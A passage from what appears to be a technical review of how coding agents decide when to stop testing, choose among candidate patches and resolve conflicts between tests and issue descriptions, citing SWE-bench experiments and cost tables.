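| Net value | $5.90 | −$0.38 | $2.25 |

For a small fix such as the one to `average`, the first test is clearly worthwhile. If it passes, the chance of an error falls from 20% to 5% by Bayes' rule. A second, similar test would probably miss any remaining error. It isn't worth running, even if it took no time or compute, because it is more likely to cause damage than to lead to a repair. A test of a different risk, such as an empty tuple, could still be worthwhile because it has a better chance of revealing a remaining error.

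A long feature justifies much more testing because the code is more likely to be wrong, and Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely notice an error left over from a failed stage. The extra testing is most useful for earlier requirements that the agent hasn't checked recently, since rerunning the latest tests would reveal little.

Yang and colleagues estimated the price of waiting for another passing test run on the same patch:

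price per extra resolved issue = extra cost per run / increase in success rate

If waiting for another pass uses 40,000 more tokens per run and raises success by 2 percentage points, each extra resolved issue takes 2 million tokens. With Qwen3.6-27B in the SWE-agent scaffold, each further pass up to the fourth raised success by 0.6 to 2.6 points and used 0.8 to 8.4 million tokens per extra resolved issue. With the same model in mini-SWE-agent, further passes changed success by at most 0.1 points on 178 tasks, but stopping at the first pass lowered it by 3.0 points on another 115 tasks. A team would need to measure the effect of waiting in its own scaffold.

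### Rules for stopping early

The two simplest rules are to submit at the first passing test run, or to wait until the same patch has passed twice. Yang and colleagues applied both to recorded runs:

| Model and scaffold | Rule | Change in model cost | Change in issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | First pass | −24% to −31% | as low as −3.9 points |
| | Two passes | −22.8% | −1.0 point |
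| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | First pass | −59.9% | −5.4 points |
| | Two passes | −54.2% | −2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | First pass | −19.0% | +1.7 points |
| | Two passes | −13.5% | +0.9 points |

Waiting for two passes saves almost as much as stopping at the first and usually loses less. The 1.0-point loss was measured on 386 new runs, too few to rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

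The loss depends on what the agent would have done next:

loss = share of runs stopped × share of those whose patch would have changed × net repairs per change

With two passes in SWE-agent, this loss is 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or 2.8 percentage points. In mini-SWE-agent, the patch would have changed in only 10% of the stopped runs, so stopping lost much less. DeepSeek's later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping helped. A team can get the first two factors from its own logs, but it needs tests the agent hasn't seen to measure the third.

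These rules work only for agents that run the project's tests. Qwen3-Coder checked its fixes mostly with its own scripts, so the two-pass rule never applied. Counting a script that exits without an error as a pass works poorly, since stopping Qwen3.6-27B at the first such pass lowered its score by 8.7 points.

When asked at its first passing test whether it had finished, Qwen3.6-27B chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although 61% to 72% of the patches it kept working on were already correct. Telling it in advance to submit once the relevant tests passed cut costs by only 8.4%.

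Confidence scores can work better if the agent has a similar case to compare with. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collects summaries of issues that agents have already solved and retrieves the most similar one for each new issue. After each edit or test run, the model rates its confidence in the patch from 0 to 100, and a score above 90 ends the run. When a scaffold generates several candidate patches, a score above 90 or below 40 stops it from generating more, since another attempt is either unnecessary or unlikely to help.

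On SWE-bench Verified, this cut costs by 19% to 55% across three agents, each tested with two models. The success rate never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it rose by more than 7 points for Agentless, the weakest of the three. Limiting the number of turns saved more (41% on average) but lowered the success rate by 10.7 points, because it stopped agents whether or not they had a good patch.

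Without the past examples, early stopping lowered Trae Agent's success rate by 10.4 points. The reliability of high scores also varied by agent and model. Among patches rated above 90, 92.6% were correct for Trae Agent with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 63.6% for Agentless with GPT-5-mini. A team should therefore compare scores with actual results before choosing a threshold.

The reported savings leave out the cost of building the collection. For mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5-mini, the collection cost $7.10 to build and saved $3.11 over 500 issues. For Trae Agent with the same model, it cost $22.50 and saved about $46.

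Saving a copy of the patch whenever the tests pass, for example with a Git commit, is also sensible. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports five failed runs in which the agent wrote a patch identical to the human fix and later destroyed it. In all five, the earlier patch passed the hidden tests. The researchers found these patches by comparing edits with the human fix, which an agent can't do in practice. Yang and colleagues tried a practical method. If the agent changed a passing patch and never got another pass, the last passing patch was submitted. This gained at most 0.4 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 2.6 for DeepSeek. Saving a copy takes almost no effort, so even a small gain is worthwhile.

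### Choosing among several patches

Making several attempts at an issue raises the chance that one patch is correct, but the agent or scaffold then has to pick it out. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5.4 nano make eight attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the issues, and at least one of the eight was correct for 79.0%. Having models criticize the patches and compare them in pairs raised the score to 76.4%, about 78% of the possible gain. The selector needs useful evidence. With another model, giving the selector more information about the project raised the share of the possible gain from 24% to 40% on the same patches.

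Tests can supply such evidence. Agentless generates 40 candidate patches per issue and checks them with tests that reproduce the bug as well as existing tests, according to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025). But choosing the patch that passes the most tests can go badly wrong. Suppose an agent has written four versions of `average` and four tests:

| Version | `average([2, 4, 6]) == 4` | `average([]) is None` | `average([]) == 0` | `average([]) + 1 == 1` | Passed |
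|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: returns `None` for anything empty | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| B: returns `None` only for `[]` | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| C: returns 0 | pass | fail | pass | pass | 3 |
| D: returns 0, written differently | pass | fail | pass | pass | 3 |

C and D get the highest count because two tests contain the same misreading as they do. CodeT, which also rewards agreement among solutions, would choose them too. *EGSS* (2026) describes the same danger in voting, where several attempts can agree on a plausible but wrong fix. *B4* (2024) uses Bayes' rule to choose among programs when the tests may also be wrong, but it assumes that a program's correctness is independent of a test's, which is false when both share a misreading.

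A better approach is to find an input for which the candidates give different results and work out the right result from the issue. Here `average([])` separates A and B from C and D, and the issue specifies `None`. Then `average(())` separates A from B, which settles the choice. More tests like `average([2, 4, 6])` would not separate these four versions.

Discarding every patch that fails a generated test can discard most of the correct ones too. In one experiment that the review cites, 47.8% of the patches that passed such a filter were correct, but the filter kept only 20% of the correct patches. It's safer to discard patches that break reliable existing tests and use the generated tests to rank the rest.

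### When a test and the issue disagree

A failing test may be wrong, so the agent should compare what it requires with what the issue requests before changing the code.

| Conflict | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own test contradicts the issue | The test requires 0, but the issue asks for `None` | Correct the test and check that it fails on the original code |
| An existing test contradicts the issue | An old test expects `average([])` to crash | Update the test if the issue clearly asks for the change, and report the edit |
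| A test that a person supplied or approved contradicts the issue | The user's test requires 0 | Stop and ask |
| The issue doesn't settle the point | The test requires an error for the text `"abc"` | Look in the documentation and existing code, then ask or remove the assertion |

The bottom row is the easiest to get wrong, because a precise test can look authoritative. GPT-5.6 Sol's test for the web server Caddy, described earlier, rejected a correct patch because of an empty setting that the issue never mentioned. It also didn't check the order of network addresses, which the official tests check even though the issue didn't mention it. Lu and colleagues found that the test accepted 49.1% of correct patches and rejected 66.2% of incorrect ones. An agent that treated this test as a requirement would often have rewritten working code.

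If the test is right and several repairs have failed, the decision to start again should depend on whether a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed than continuing, given the remaining budget. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that a good prediction of failure isn't enough to justify a restart. Suppose half of all runs would succeed, and a monitor correctly identifies 90% of the failures and 90% of the successes. If restarts never work, restarting whenever the monitor predicts failure lowers the success rate by 5 points, because it discards some runs that would have succeeded. If restarts work 80% of the time, the same policy raises the success rate by 35 points.

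When the obstacle is outside the agent's control, such as a read-only folder, neither choice helps. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that giving agents a tool to ask a person for help cut the share of blocked runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The requests nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified. A scaffold can require the agent to include in its request the current patch, the tests it ran on that version and any remaining failures, so the person doesn't have to repeat the work.
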